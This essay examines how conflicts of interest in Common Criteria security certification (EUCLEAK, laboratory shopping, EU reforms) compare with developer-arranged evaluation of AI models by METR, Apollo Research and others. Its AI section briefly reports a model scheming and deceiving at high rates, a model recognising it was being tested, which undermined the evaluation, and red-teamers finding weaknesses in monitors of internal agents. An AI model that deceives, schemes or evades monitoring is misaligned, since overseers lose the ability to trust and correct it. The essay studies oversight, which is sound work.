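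It would be harsh to blame the evaluators for not inventing the EUCLEAK attack, but they could have questioned why the inversion's timing varied. Roche believes the attack was the first of its kind on this algorithm, which a 2020 academic paper had described as considered safe. The work took him two years, with long pauses, and at one point he decided to give it up for good. But his first measurements already showed that the inversion took a varying amount of time, which surprised him in such a sensitive operation. The evaluators also had the source code, while Roche had to infer the design from electromagnetic signals, and BSI had issued guidance in 2011 on testing elliptic-curve software for leaks of this general kind.

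*Reuse of an earlier evaluation* helps explain how EUCLEAK got past about 80 evaluations. Suppose each team had worked independently and had a 10% chance of noticing the flaw. The probability that all 80 would miss it is

$$0.9^{80} \approx 0.0002$$

or about one in 4,600. Either the chance of noticing was far below 10%, or the evaluations were not really independent. At a 1% chance each, all 80 would miss it about 45% of the time, so the calculation does not prove reuse. But BSI's reports from 2024 and 2025 both state that evaluators reused specific results from the previous round. Janovsky and colleagues add that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's re-evaluations.

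Mistakes also spread when a card maker builds on a certified chip. The Feitian smartcard that Roche practised on, or a closely related one, had a Norwegian certificate at EAL5+ and contained Infineon's chip and library, which Germany had already certified. Reusing earlier evaluations saves a great deal of money, and a laboratory would have little reason to repeat sound work, but as a result 80 certificates can depend on far fewer than 80 examinations of the faulty code.

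*Lax testing* is the hardest explanation to establish, because outsiders cannot see what the evaluators did. Minerva is one of the better candidates, because the laboratory that evaluated the card could have read that the fast functions were unprotected and checked which ones the card used. In another case, a vendor fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, though all three were public before the product was first certified. Evaluators are supposed to search public sources for such vulnerabilities, but they may have judged the flaws out of scope. Neither case shows that a laboratory tested leniently to keep a vendor's business.

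Laboratory shopping alone does not explain the worst of these flaws well. Germany certified the chip in Taiwan's cards, the library behind ROCA and nearly all the products on Roche's EUCLEAK list. Anderson described the German scheme as almost impossibly difficult, so a vendor looking for the easiest country is unlikely to have chosen it. The EUCLEAK evaluations also used the top two of the five levels for vulnerability testing. Vendors could still have preferred a lenient laboratory within Germany, and a strict scheme can have weaknesses. But moving every evaluation to a country like Germany would not have prevented ROCA or EUCLEAK.

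### Why a count of flaws is not enough

It would be just as wrong to conclude from these cases that Germany's evaluations are bad. The number of flaws that become public depends on three things: how many the product had when the vendor submitted it (*F*), what share the evaluators missed (*m*), and what share of those outsiders later found and published (*r*):

$$\text{known flaws} = F \times m \times r$$

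Only *m*, the share of flaws the laboratory misses, measures the laboratory's work. Suppose a strict laboratory receives products with ten flaws each and misses 20% of them, and researchers later find half of the rest. Each product then has 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 known flaw. A lenient laboratory receives simpler products with four flaws each and misses half, but the few researchers interested in these products find only a quarter of what is left, which gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 known flaws per product. Judged by known flaws, the lenient laboratory appears twice as good, although it misses flaws two and a half times as often.

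Researchers have good reason to study German-certified chips, which are in passports, bank cards and computers around the world. But there is usually no public record of the flaws that evaluators catch.

To isolate *m*, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar products that another laboratory had evaluated and that outsiders had examined just as hard. To learn whether certification helps at all, they would need similar uncertified products. The closest existing comparison is with open-source software. Janovsky and colleagues found much the same kinds of weakness in certified products, most often buffer overflows, a common memory-handling error. But they compared the mix of weaknesses rather than the number per product, so certified products could have a tenth as many flaws as uncertified ones and still show the same mix.

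## Attempts to repair the system, 2009 to 2026

Governments changed the Common Criteria several times after 2009, although they still had no published figures on which laboratories missed the most flaws. They prescribed tests, limited which foreign certificates they had to accept, and wrote new rules for supervising laboratories and certifiers. Vendors could still choose their laboratory after each of these reforms.

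### Prescribed tests in the United States

By August 2013, NIAP accepted a product for evaluation only if it conformed to a NIAP-approved protection profile. Each profile came with its own tests for the kind of product it covered. NIST's *Revision of the NVLAP Common Criteria Testing Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2013), a bulletin for laboratories, gives EAL1 as the minimum assurance level, but a profile could require a higher one.

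Calder now had to adopt an approved profile for the firewall instead of writing its own list of claims and picking an assurance level, and the laboratory had to run the profile's tests. atsec describes a later, stricter rule that vendors must claim every profile that matches the product's core functions. If a product connects by Wi-Fi, for example, NIAP may ask why the evaluation leaves out the Wi-Fi requirements. This makes it harder for a vendor to pass by dropping a faulty feature from the evaluation.

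Prescribed tests also leave a laboratory less room to be lenient. If every evaluator must send a firewall the same malformed traffic and record the response, a government reviewer can see when one has skipped the test. The search for unknown weaknesses still depends on the evaluator's skill and effort.

NIAP also began sending NIST an analysis of the laboratory's proficiency after every evaluation. These reports replaced periodic proficiency tests as evidence for keeping accreditation, so NIST, which could punish a laboratory, saw more of its ordinary work. NIST added penalty points five years later.

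The commercial relationship between vendors and laboratories stayed the same. Vendors still submit their products to commercial laboratories, according to *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems*, NIAP's brochure about the new system. NIAP promises vendors more predictability, greater speed and lower cost.

### The evaluators' objection

In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, head of a German laboratory, argued against prescribed tests. He wrote that products of the same type differ too much for any checklist to cover what matters in each. He would accept a doctor who starts with a checklist, but would leave one who could diagnose only the diseases on it. He wanted certifiers to approve laboratories for proven expertise, ban charlatans, and make evaluators explain their verdicts so that others could challenge them.

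Krummeck had a commercial interest here, because experienced evaluators are worth less if anyone can run the tests. But he also admitted, awkwardly for his own industry, that the Common Criteria countries had "utterly failed" to establish a common and sufficiently high standard, and that some had apparently decided they could not trust the others' certificates. This lends some support from inside the system to Anderson's claim that strictness varied by country, although Krummeck named no countries and was partly guessing at officials' motives.

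His colleague Helmut Kurth had helped write a profile for operating systems. In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Kurth recalls a discussion of whether the evaluator of an open-source product could read its source code, which was already available to any attacker. One national scheme initially said no, because that would make evaluations less comparable.

An invented example shows when prescribed tests are worth having. A firewall has ten flaws, and the prescribed tests find four of them whichever laboratory runs them. If laboratories design their own tests, a diligent one finds seven flaws and a lax one finds one. When diligent laboratories do a share *q* of the evaluations, the average number found is

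$$7q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 6q$$

This exceeds four only if *q* is more than one half. If vendors seek out lax laboratories, they push *q* down, so prescribed tests make most sense where laboratory shopping is common. Prescribed tests also stop the best laboratories from finding the other three flaws, unless the scheme leaves time for an open search too. A reader who replied to Krummeck said that NIAP had not compromised on this search. The reader also defended the reform for its speed, since the old process had certified products that vendors no longer sold.

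### What other countries had to accept

The countries in the recognition agreement wanted to share profiles of this kind. In September 2012 their management committee met in Paris and endorsed *collaborative protection profiles*, which governments, vendors and laboratories would write together and several countries would use when buying products. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all members supported the profiles, but two objected to limiting recognition of other certificates to EAL2.

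The new agreement adopted the limit and took effect on 8 September 2014, the ratification date given in BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. A certificate based on a collaborative profile can be recognized abroad up to EAL4. If a certificate at EAL3 or above isn't based on such a profile, other members need only treat it as EAL2, as Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains. If Calder wrote its own claims and earned an EAL4 certificate in Germany, an American agency would only have to recognize it as EAL2.

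This gave vendors less reason to take a product to a lenient country, because a foreign certificate either counted for little or came from a laboratory that had run the common tests. But vendors could still go abroad and choose the laboratory there.

The change may also have shifted some of the cost to customers. atsec (2012) argued that a widely recognised certificate spreads the expense over a large market, whereas a customer who requires an evaluation outside the agreement will have to bear all of it. Hospitals or agencies that wanted a deeper examination than other countries would recognise might therefore have to pay for it, presumably through the product's price. This was a laboratory's prediction, and the agreement did not require customers to pay.

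Collaborative profiles were slow to arrive. In August 2013 Kurth counted 119 profiles on the Common Criteria website, none of them collaborative. His larger complaint was that the members had not specified how competent laboratories and national schemes must be, or how to check that their results were comparable. *Assurance and Sustainability* dates the first collaborative profiles to 2015. An early one covered network devices such as routers, and its accompanying tests had reached version 3.0 by April 2023 (ND iTC's *Evaluation Activities for Network Device cPP* (2023)). Laboratories must use these tests whenever a product claims to meet the profile.

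### Vendors help to write the examination

There is a good case for involving vendors, because they know how their products work and a profile that nobody can meet will produce no certified products. A joint profile also stops one company from writing requirements that suit only itself. The management committee hoped the profiles would become "tools for fair competition".

Anderson thought this had failed. He wrote in *Assurance and Sustainability* that by 2020 vendor interests had "completely captured" the Common Criteria outside Europe. He pointed to the catalogue of certified products, where American companies offered firewalls and routers and Japanese companies offered printers and fax machines. A certified fax machine behaved as people expect a fax machine to behave, without encrypting faxes. He added that most customers could not tell a certificate under a collaborative profile, which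 counted as EAL4, from an EAL4+ certificate under the older and more demanding rules.

The fax machine example shows that a profile can require very little, but vendors may not have been responsible, because the governments in the working group may have wanted no more. To demonstrate capture, a critic would need drafts showing that vendors struck out requirements officials had proposed.

Vendors can also gain from requirements that are too strict. Anderson describes smartcard makers pressing laboratories to demand that developers of other cryptographic products work on computers without an internet connection. Working this way is easy for a smartcard company but expensive for a competitor that uses cloud services to write its software. Anderson doubts that the isolation would stop a capable attacker and thinks the aim was to keep competitors out of the market.

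A profile therefore weakens one vendor's control over its own evaluation and gives the industry a say in every vendor's evaluation. American lock makers had the same kind of say when the standards for high-security locks did not cover bumping. The hospital is no better represented than before unless its government speaks for it in the working group.

### The European group behind smartcard certificates

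European countries kept a separate agreement for products that needed deeper evaluation, mainly smartcards and similar devices. The Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS) ran it. Eight governments took part in the 2010 version, the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates*: France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain, Finland and Norway.

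All the members accepted certificates up to EAL4. They accepted higher ones only in specified technical fields, and only from certification bodies that had proved their competence there. Every member had to consent to a new certification body, after first observing it certify a product. The group then aimed to have at least two other members reassess each body every five years or sooner, giving priority to any suspected of breaking the rules. A working group also shared attack methods so that laboratories in different countries would try the same ones.

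If members could not settle a dispute, a country could refuse to recognise the certificates in question. This penalty fell on the certification body and the vendor, and only indirectly on the laboratory. The agreement required each certification body to make sure that its laboratories worked impartially and competently, but it still let the vendor choose the laboratory.

Anderson described SOG-IS as a committee of intelligence agencies. That fits Britain's member, CESG, but Sweden sent its defence procurement agency and Finland its communications regulator. He thought companies and countries later undermined the group's work by gaming the system. The flawed Infineon chips passed through this stricter part of the system, so close government supervision did not catch every serious flaw.

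In a rule that became important later, SOG-IS allowed each country only one certification body and excluded purely commercial ones, because its members wanted recognition to rest on trust between governments.

### Britain stops issuing certificates

Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates on 1 October 2019. The NCSC, the GCHQ body that had taken over CESG's work, gives the official reasons on its page *Common Criteria*: evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, few British vendors or buyers wanted certificates, and running a scheme was no longer a good use of the agency's resources. The NCSC did not mention lenient laboratories. According to Anderson, British officials had concluded by 2017 that the criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security.

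The withdrawal was only partial. Britain still recognises other countries' certificates and helps to write collaborative profiles. A GCHQ insider told Anderson that the agency gives each foreign certificate "precisely the weight it deserves".

Britain already had a national scheme, Commercial Product Assurance, in which laboratories tested products against requirements written by the NCSC or industry. Blancco's *Is Your Data Sanitization Method Compliant as NCSC CPA Certification Changes?*, a vendor's blog post, reports that since 2022 the NCSC has run the scheme only for smart meters. A schedule from UKAS (2025) still accredits KPMG to carry out the scheme's evaluations.

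For most other purposes, officials turned from products to the companies that make and use them. Under Cyber Essentials, a company answers questions about its own basic protections, and somebody validates the answers. In 2020 this cost £300. The government requires it of contractors that supply IT services or handle personal data. At this level no laboratory does any testing, so the company can't shop around for a lenient one, but a flaw in its firewall could go undetected.

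Anderson saw more promise in a private alternative. Bitsight, a ratings company, scans the internet and counts how many of a company's servers lack current security updates or show signs of a break-in. Insurers use the scores to assess clients. A company cannot choose a more lenient rater, and the insurer using the score will pay if the company is hacked. The fire insurers who set up Underwriters' Laboratories were in a similar position. However, an outside scan reveals nothing about the design of a firewall, and it can mislead. If a company sets up a deliberately weak server for a school hacking competition, its rating may fall by more than 10%.

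### The EU scheme admits private certifiers

The EU took the opposite course from Britain and made the Common Criteria part of its law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up a single European scheme, EUCC, based on the SOG-IS agreement. EUCC replaced the national schemes on 27 February 2025, but evaluations already in progress under those schemes had another year to finish.

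EUCC certificates come in two grades, "substantial" and "high", depending on how thoroughly evaluators searched for vulnerabilities. An ordinary EAL4 evaluation counts as high. Neither grade allows vendors to assess their own products.

Every laboratory needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. ENISA's *Accreditation of ITSEFs for EUCC* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, interprets that general standard for security testing. For the high grade, a laboratory also needs authorisation from a national authority, which interviews its staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation. The authorisation covers only the kinds of product the authority names. It lasts no longer than the accreditation, and the authority must withdraw it if the laboratory stops meeting the conditions.

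Certification bodies go through a similar process and can now be private companies. One such company, atsec, offers EUCC certification and advertises a commercial certifier as "often a faster and more flexible way" to get a certificate that meets the same standards.

This ends the limit of one certification body per country, a safeguard that SOG-IS had insisted on and that the director of the British scheme had cited in its defence. Under the EU scheme, Calder may be able to shop for its reviewers as well as its laboratory. A certifier that needs applicants has the same reason to please vendors as a laboratory does, although atsec may well be as careful as any government office. Private certifiers also add capacity, which NIAP badly lacked in 2006.

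### Who selects and pays under the EU rules

An annex to the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the legal basis for EUCC, sets the independence rules for "conformity assessment bodies", which include both laboratories and certifiers. Each must be "a third-party body that is independent of the organisation" or product it assesses (Better Regulation, *Requirements to be met by conformity assessment bodies*, 2019). The pay of top managers and assessors must not depend on "the number of conformity assessments carried out or on the results", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

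This is stricter than the British rules of the 1990s, which banned deals that depended on a certificate. An EU evaluator cannot receive a bonus for passing products or for evaluating more of them. But the rule doesn't cover the laboratory's own income, and its managers know that it still earns more by winning more contracts.

The regulation's articles do not specify who selects or pays the laboratory. They call the vendor the "applicant" and require it to give the laboratory and the certifier the information they need. One article mentions laboratories working as subcontractors. If the certifier hires the laboratory in this way, the vendor no longer chooses the laboratory directly but may still pick the certifier. The regulation does not prevent Calder from choosing and paying a laboratory much as it would have in 1996.

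Buyers get more information because ENISA must publish every certificate, its current status, the certification report and lists of approved laboratories. It does not have to publish the full technical report.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the one from 2019.

### Checking the laboratory's work after certification

Each year a national authority must check at least 4% of EUCC certificates, chosen according to risk. If the choice were random and independent each year, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of a check during a normal five-year life:

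$$1 - 0.96^5 \approx 0.18$$

The authority can take the laboratory's identity into account, so it could concentrate on one it distrusts. The weakness is that when the authority asks for a further review, the body that issued the certificate carries it out, with help from the laboratory that did the evaluation. In Gujarat, by contrast, outsiders repeated the measurements. The EU authority also has its own powers of investigation, and much will depend on how often it uses them.

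The regulation is better on what happens after somebody catches a careless laboratory. The authority must identify the certificates that may be affected, and it can have another laboratory repeat tests. The certifier then keeps or withdraws each certificate. The authority also reviews the laboratory's authorisation and, where necessary, reports the laboratory to the accreditation body. This procedure for separating good certificates from bad ones should make officials less reluctant to punish a laboratory.

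EUCC also requires certifiers that issue high-grade certificates to undergo peer assessment at least every five years, whereas SOG-IS called its assessments voluntary. The assessors may visit laboratories and question evaluators. Under EUCC, if a certifier misses the deadline for fixing problems the assessors found, a group of national authorities can publish a negative opinion together with the assessment report. This gives buyers, for the first time, a reason to distrust a named certifier.

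Other duties fall on the vendor. *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the Cybersecurity Act, acknowledges that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security, and EUCC requires vendors to deal with vulnerabilities after they have the certificate. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the Calder 5:

1. Calder records the report and analyses whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.
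2. If the flaw probably affects the certificate, Calder sends its analysis to the certifier or the national authority. It must also warn certified vendors whose products are built on the Calder 5.
3. Calder proposes a repair, and the certifier reviews the certificate.
4. If an attacker of the strength the evaluation assumed could exploit the flaw and Calder cannot repair it, the certifier must withdraw the certificate.
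5. The national authority passes information about the flaw to its counterparts in other countries, who can ask whether it affects other products.

The second and fifth steps might have helped Estonia, which missed the early warning about its identity cards. The first step depends heavily on Calder, because the vendor is the first to judge whether its own flaw matters. The certifier can ask for the underlying information, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

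A certifier can also suspend a certificate, normally for up to 42 days and never for more than a year. The vendor must then tell its customers about the suspension and give any reasons that are not sensitive. Under the older schemes, a hospital might have learned of a problem only by rereading a public list.

### Assessment bodies under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law, will bring outside assessment to products that never needed a Common Criteria certificate. Its main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves, but some products, including firewalls, need an outside assessment or a suitable European certificate. A manufacturer that uses an assessment body chooses which one to apply to.

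The bodies that do this work must meet rules much like those in the Cybersecurity Act. Prighter's *Notification of conformity assessment bodies* reproduces the same ban on tying assessors' pay to the number or results of assessments. The new Act also bars activities that could compromise a body's independence, particularly consultancy. British laboratories in the 1990s commonly did such consultancy for vendors whose products they then evaluated. National authorities must assess a body again under the new Act even if it is already approved for EUCC (Prighter).

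Assessors must also be "free from all pressures and inducements, particularly financial", according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*. Like the American conflict-of-interest rule of 1999, this requirement works only if the manufacturer's fee does not count as an inducement.

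## Who chooses and pays the evaluators of AI models, 2023 to 2026

AI developers arrange most outside testing of their models by invitation. Unlike the laboratories in the security schemes, these testers are not licensed, and no certification body reviews their reports.

The practice started small in the first half of 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release to see whether the models could act on their own in dangerous ways. That December the team became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, according to METR's *Updates*.

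An AI model has no security target. Evaluators look for abilities and tendencies that could cause serious harm, such as skill at hacking or a readiness to deceive the people in charge. The developer and the evaluator usually decide between themselves what the tests will cover.

### The terms for different evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But developers give it a significant amount of free model use in the form of "tokens", the units in which they normally charge.

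Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Donors paid for much of its early work. Its findings often reach the public as a few paragraphs in the developer's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers outside assessors payment or free use of its models, that some decline the money, and that no payment depends on the result. OpenAI also checks what the assessors publish for confidential information and factual errors.

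Commercial firms most resemble Calder's laboratory. Irregular, for example, tests models' hacking abilities under contract to developers. Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a consulting company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The two government bodies are publicly funded. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST. At first, neither could require developers to hand over unreleased models, so both relied on voluntary agreements. The American body signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It can evaluate a model without the developer's agreement if the developer has made the model available to download, as it did in September 2025 with a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company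 DeepSeek.

| Evaluator | Who starts the work | Who pays | What the developer can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Usually the developer and METR together | Donors; developers supply free model use | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research | Usually the developer | Donors at first; developers may pay | Confidential information |
| Commercial firms | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows |
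| UK AI Security Institute | Institute and developer, by agreement | British taxpayers | Confidential information |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Both by agreement, or the Center alone for published models | American taxpayers | Confidential information that the developer supplied |

Evaluators' access varies more than the table shows. Some evaluators get only an early version of a model for a few days. Others also see its raw reasoning, a version without the usual safeguards, or internal company records. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

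A developer that dislikes a finding can dispute it, ask for redactions or decline to invite the evaluator again. Developers don't need a certificate or anything like it to release a model, so none of these five evaluators has one to withdraw.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed client

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. It contained hundreds of new problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas no earlier model had solved more than about 2%.

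On the same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many readers, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems, learned this only in the following weeks. Carina Hong, a mathematician at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known of OpenAI's special access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part had they known.

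Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch had a good reason to take the money, because original problems at this level are expensive and few other buyers wanted them. OpenAI may have wanted secrecy because competitors could have learned from the contract what it was trying to measure, though that is a guess.

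No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. OpenAI had paid for the problems and held most of the answers, but readers in December had taken the score as the result of an independent test.

In January 2025 Epoch published the details of ownership and access and said it was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. A set of that size can reveal a large benefit from leaked solutions but not a small one. Suppose a model solves 25% of the problems OpenAI has seen. If leaked solutions didn't help it and the hidden 50 are equally hard, it should solve about 12 or 13 of them, with less than a 1% chance of solving five or fewer. A model that benefited only slightly from leaked solutions might solve ten, but a model that hadn't benefited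 could easily get the same score by chance.

Epoch's test of the o3 version that OpenAI eventually released gave a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems, so Epoch's result did not prove the earlier figure false, but it did show why an outside test was worth having. When Epoch added a harder tier of 50 problems later in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding and withheld 20 of the problems.

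The client still paid after the reform, but readers now knew about the payment and Epoch had some material the client could not see. These two remedies suit a benchmark well, because anyone can compare a model's score on the hidden problems with its score on the rest. They would help less in an investigation of a company's internal records, where the developer holds all the evidence from the start.

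### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The review was small for its subject. METR's staff spent about 27 person-weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

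*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The access still went beyond what METR had expected.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9, while other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The evaluators also relied on evidence besides benchmarks, so the missing evidence mattered more than it would have if the conclusion had rested on a precise measurement.

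Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

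This went well beyond the redactions in METR's earlier published work. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage in March 2026, it found five redactions, checked the stated reason for each, and largely agreed. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was missing from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of the omissions had affected the conclusions.

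Anthropic said in November that it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible and involves more than profit. If the evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it could speed up what METR was worried about.

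METR passed on this reason without endorsing it, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had already argued against such reliance in a personal capacity. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might escape human control. Readers in an established field can trust an inspector who reports that a product met the standard, but there is no agreed standard for these measurements, so other researchers need the evidence to develop one.

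On 27 November the British House of Commons committee that covers business and science wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, calling the redactions a trade-off that the company "continue[s] to assess". Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have grounds not to publish commercial secrets, but pointed out that it could still show the committee the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

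Byrne's request concerns the main difference from the Common Criteria, under which a certification body reads the laboratory's full report. Anthropic's argument against publication is not a reason to keep METR's full report from every public body. A parliamentary committee may lack both the expertise to judge the evidence and the security to protect it, so a government institute would be a more natural choice.

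METR published an unwelcome verdict despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version gave the estimate with less certainty, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. It could compare the two versions only because it had access to the private report.

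Anthropic broadly agreed with the finding that its research was accelerating, and its chief executive had been warning about this since September. The company's handling of this finding is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle one it strongly opposed.

### Dependence without a fee

Refusing fees removes one reason for METR to please developers, but it still needs them to grant access. If Calder takes its firewall to another laboratory, the first one loses a contract but can seek work from hundreds of other vendors. METR names only five developers it has worked with on risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator that lost access to one of them would lose much of its subject matter and could not get the same records from another company.

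METR is unusually frank about the effect. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out what it gave them in return:

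- Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public learning that it had taken part.
- Each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
- The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but could not veto it. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval.

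METR writes that its need for good working relationships influenced these terms. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a shaky claim is often good practice. But METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a relying party would want, just as a comparison of laboratories would have helped GAO's auditors in 2006.

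An evaluator's social ties to AI companies can matter as well as its access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. It argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

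The last point is the strongest. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition if its staff hold no shares, and it meets most of the financial one by refusing fees. But it is hard to see how any evaluator could be operationally independent while working on company equipment, under terms the company can end. Bank supervisors also work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank cannot end its own supervision.

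A government institute that needs a developer's consent to see an unreleased model also has to stay on good terms with that developer, even if its public funding is secure. The institute's one advantage is that ministers can propose a law if developers stop cooperating.

### Whether developers have dropped their critics

No developer is publicly known to have stopped working with an evaluator because of a critical report. In the clearest examples, developers kept working with evaluators who had criticized their models. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of the model, which had schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic changed the model before release and invited Apollo back to test later models.

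A year later, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised both the reasoning and the employee survey behind it. Three months later, Anthropic let METR begin the much deeper assessment that ended in October.

These cases deserve some weight, since a company that wanted only friendly reviews could have quietly stopped asking for reviews. However, they mostly concern one developer, which presents itself as unusually careful. Having publicly promised to give evaluators access, it also needed credible ones.

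The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders would rarely find out about one. A company that used the silent exit in METR's pilot would not be mentioned in the report. METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with developers as well as their secrets, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which company they are working with. A developer that disliked a report could invite a different evaluator for its next model.

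Developers can avoid scrutiny from any evaluator by withholding access or allowing too little time. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to models before release, months after they had agreed in principle to such testing. Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. The model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without many more experiments, and Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model anyway. Neither case shows that a developer was trying to escape criticism, since companies competing to release models have other reasons to hurry.

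### What developers' invitations make possible

The strongest argument for letting developers arrange the testing is that much of it would otherwise not happen. In early 2026 an Anthropic employee proposed that a METR researcher try to defeat the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI later allowed a similar exercise by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who also found new weaknesses. Outsiders could not have done this work without permission, and both companies could then repair the weaknesses found.

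A developer can also invite an evaluator it already knows and provide an account and a contract within days. A public body might need months to select a tester, by which time the model could be out of date. Similar delays hurt vendors who waited for the NSA's ratings.

Expertise is scarce too. METR lists about 25 technical staff and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money may now be less of a constraint than people. A rule barring everyone with friends at an AI company would exclude many people who know how the models work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

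Developers also have secrets that could be stolen from evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents give developers some reason to limit what information leaves the company and to prefer evaluators whose security they have checked.

These are good reasons for developers to cooperate closely with evaluators, and for evaluators to keep some things confidential. They are weaker reasons for letting the developer alone decide who evaluates its models, when the work ends and who may read the full report. Several developers have already accepted a general duty to use outside evaluators. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and some American states will soon require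 more than a pledge.

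## Rules for AI auditors and what the laboratory record suggests

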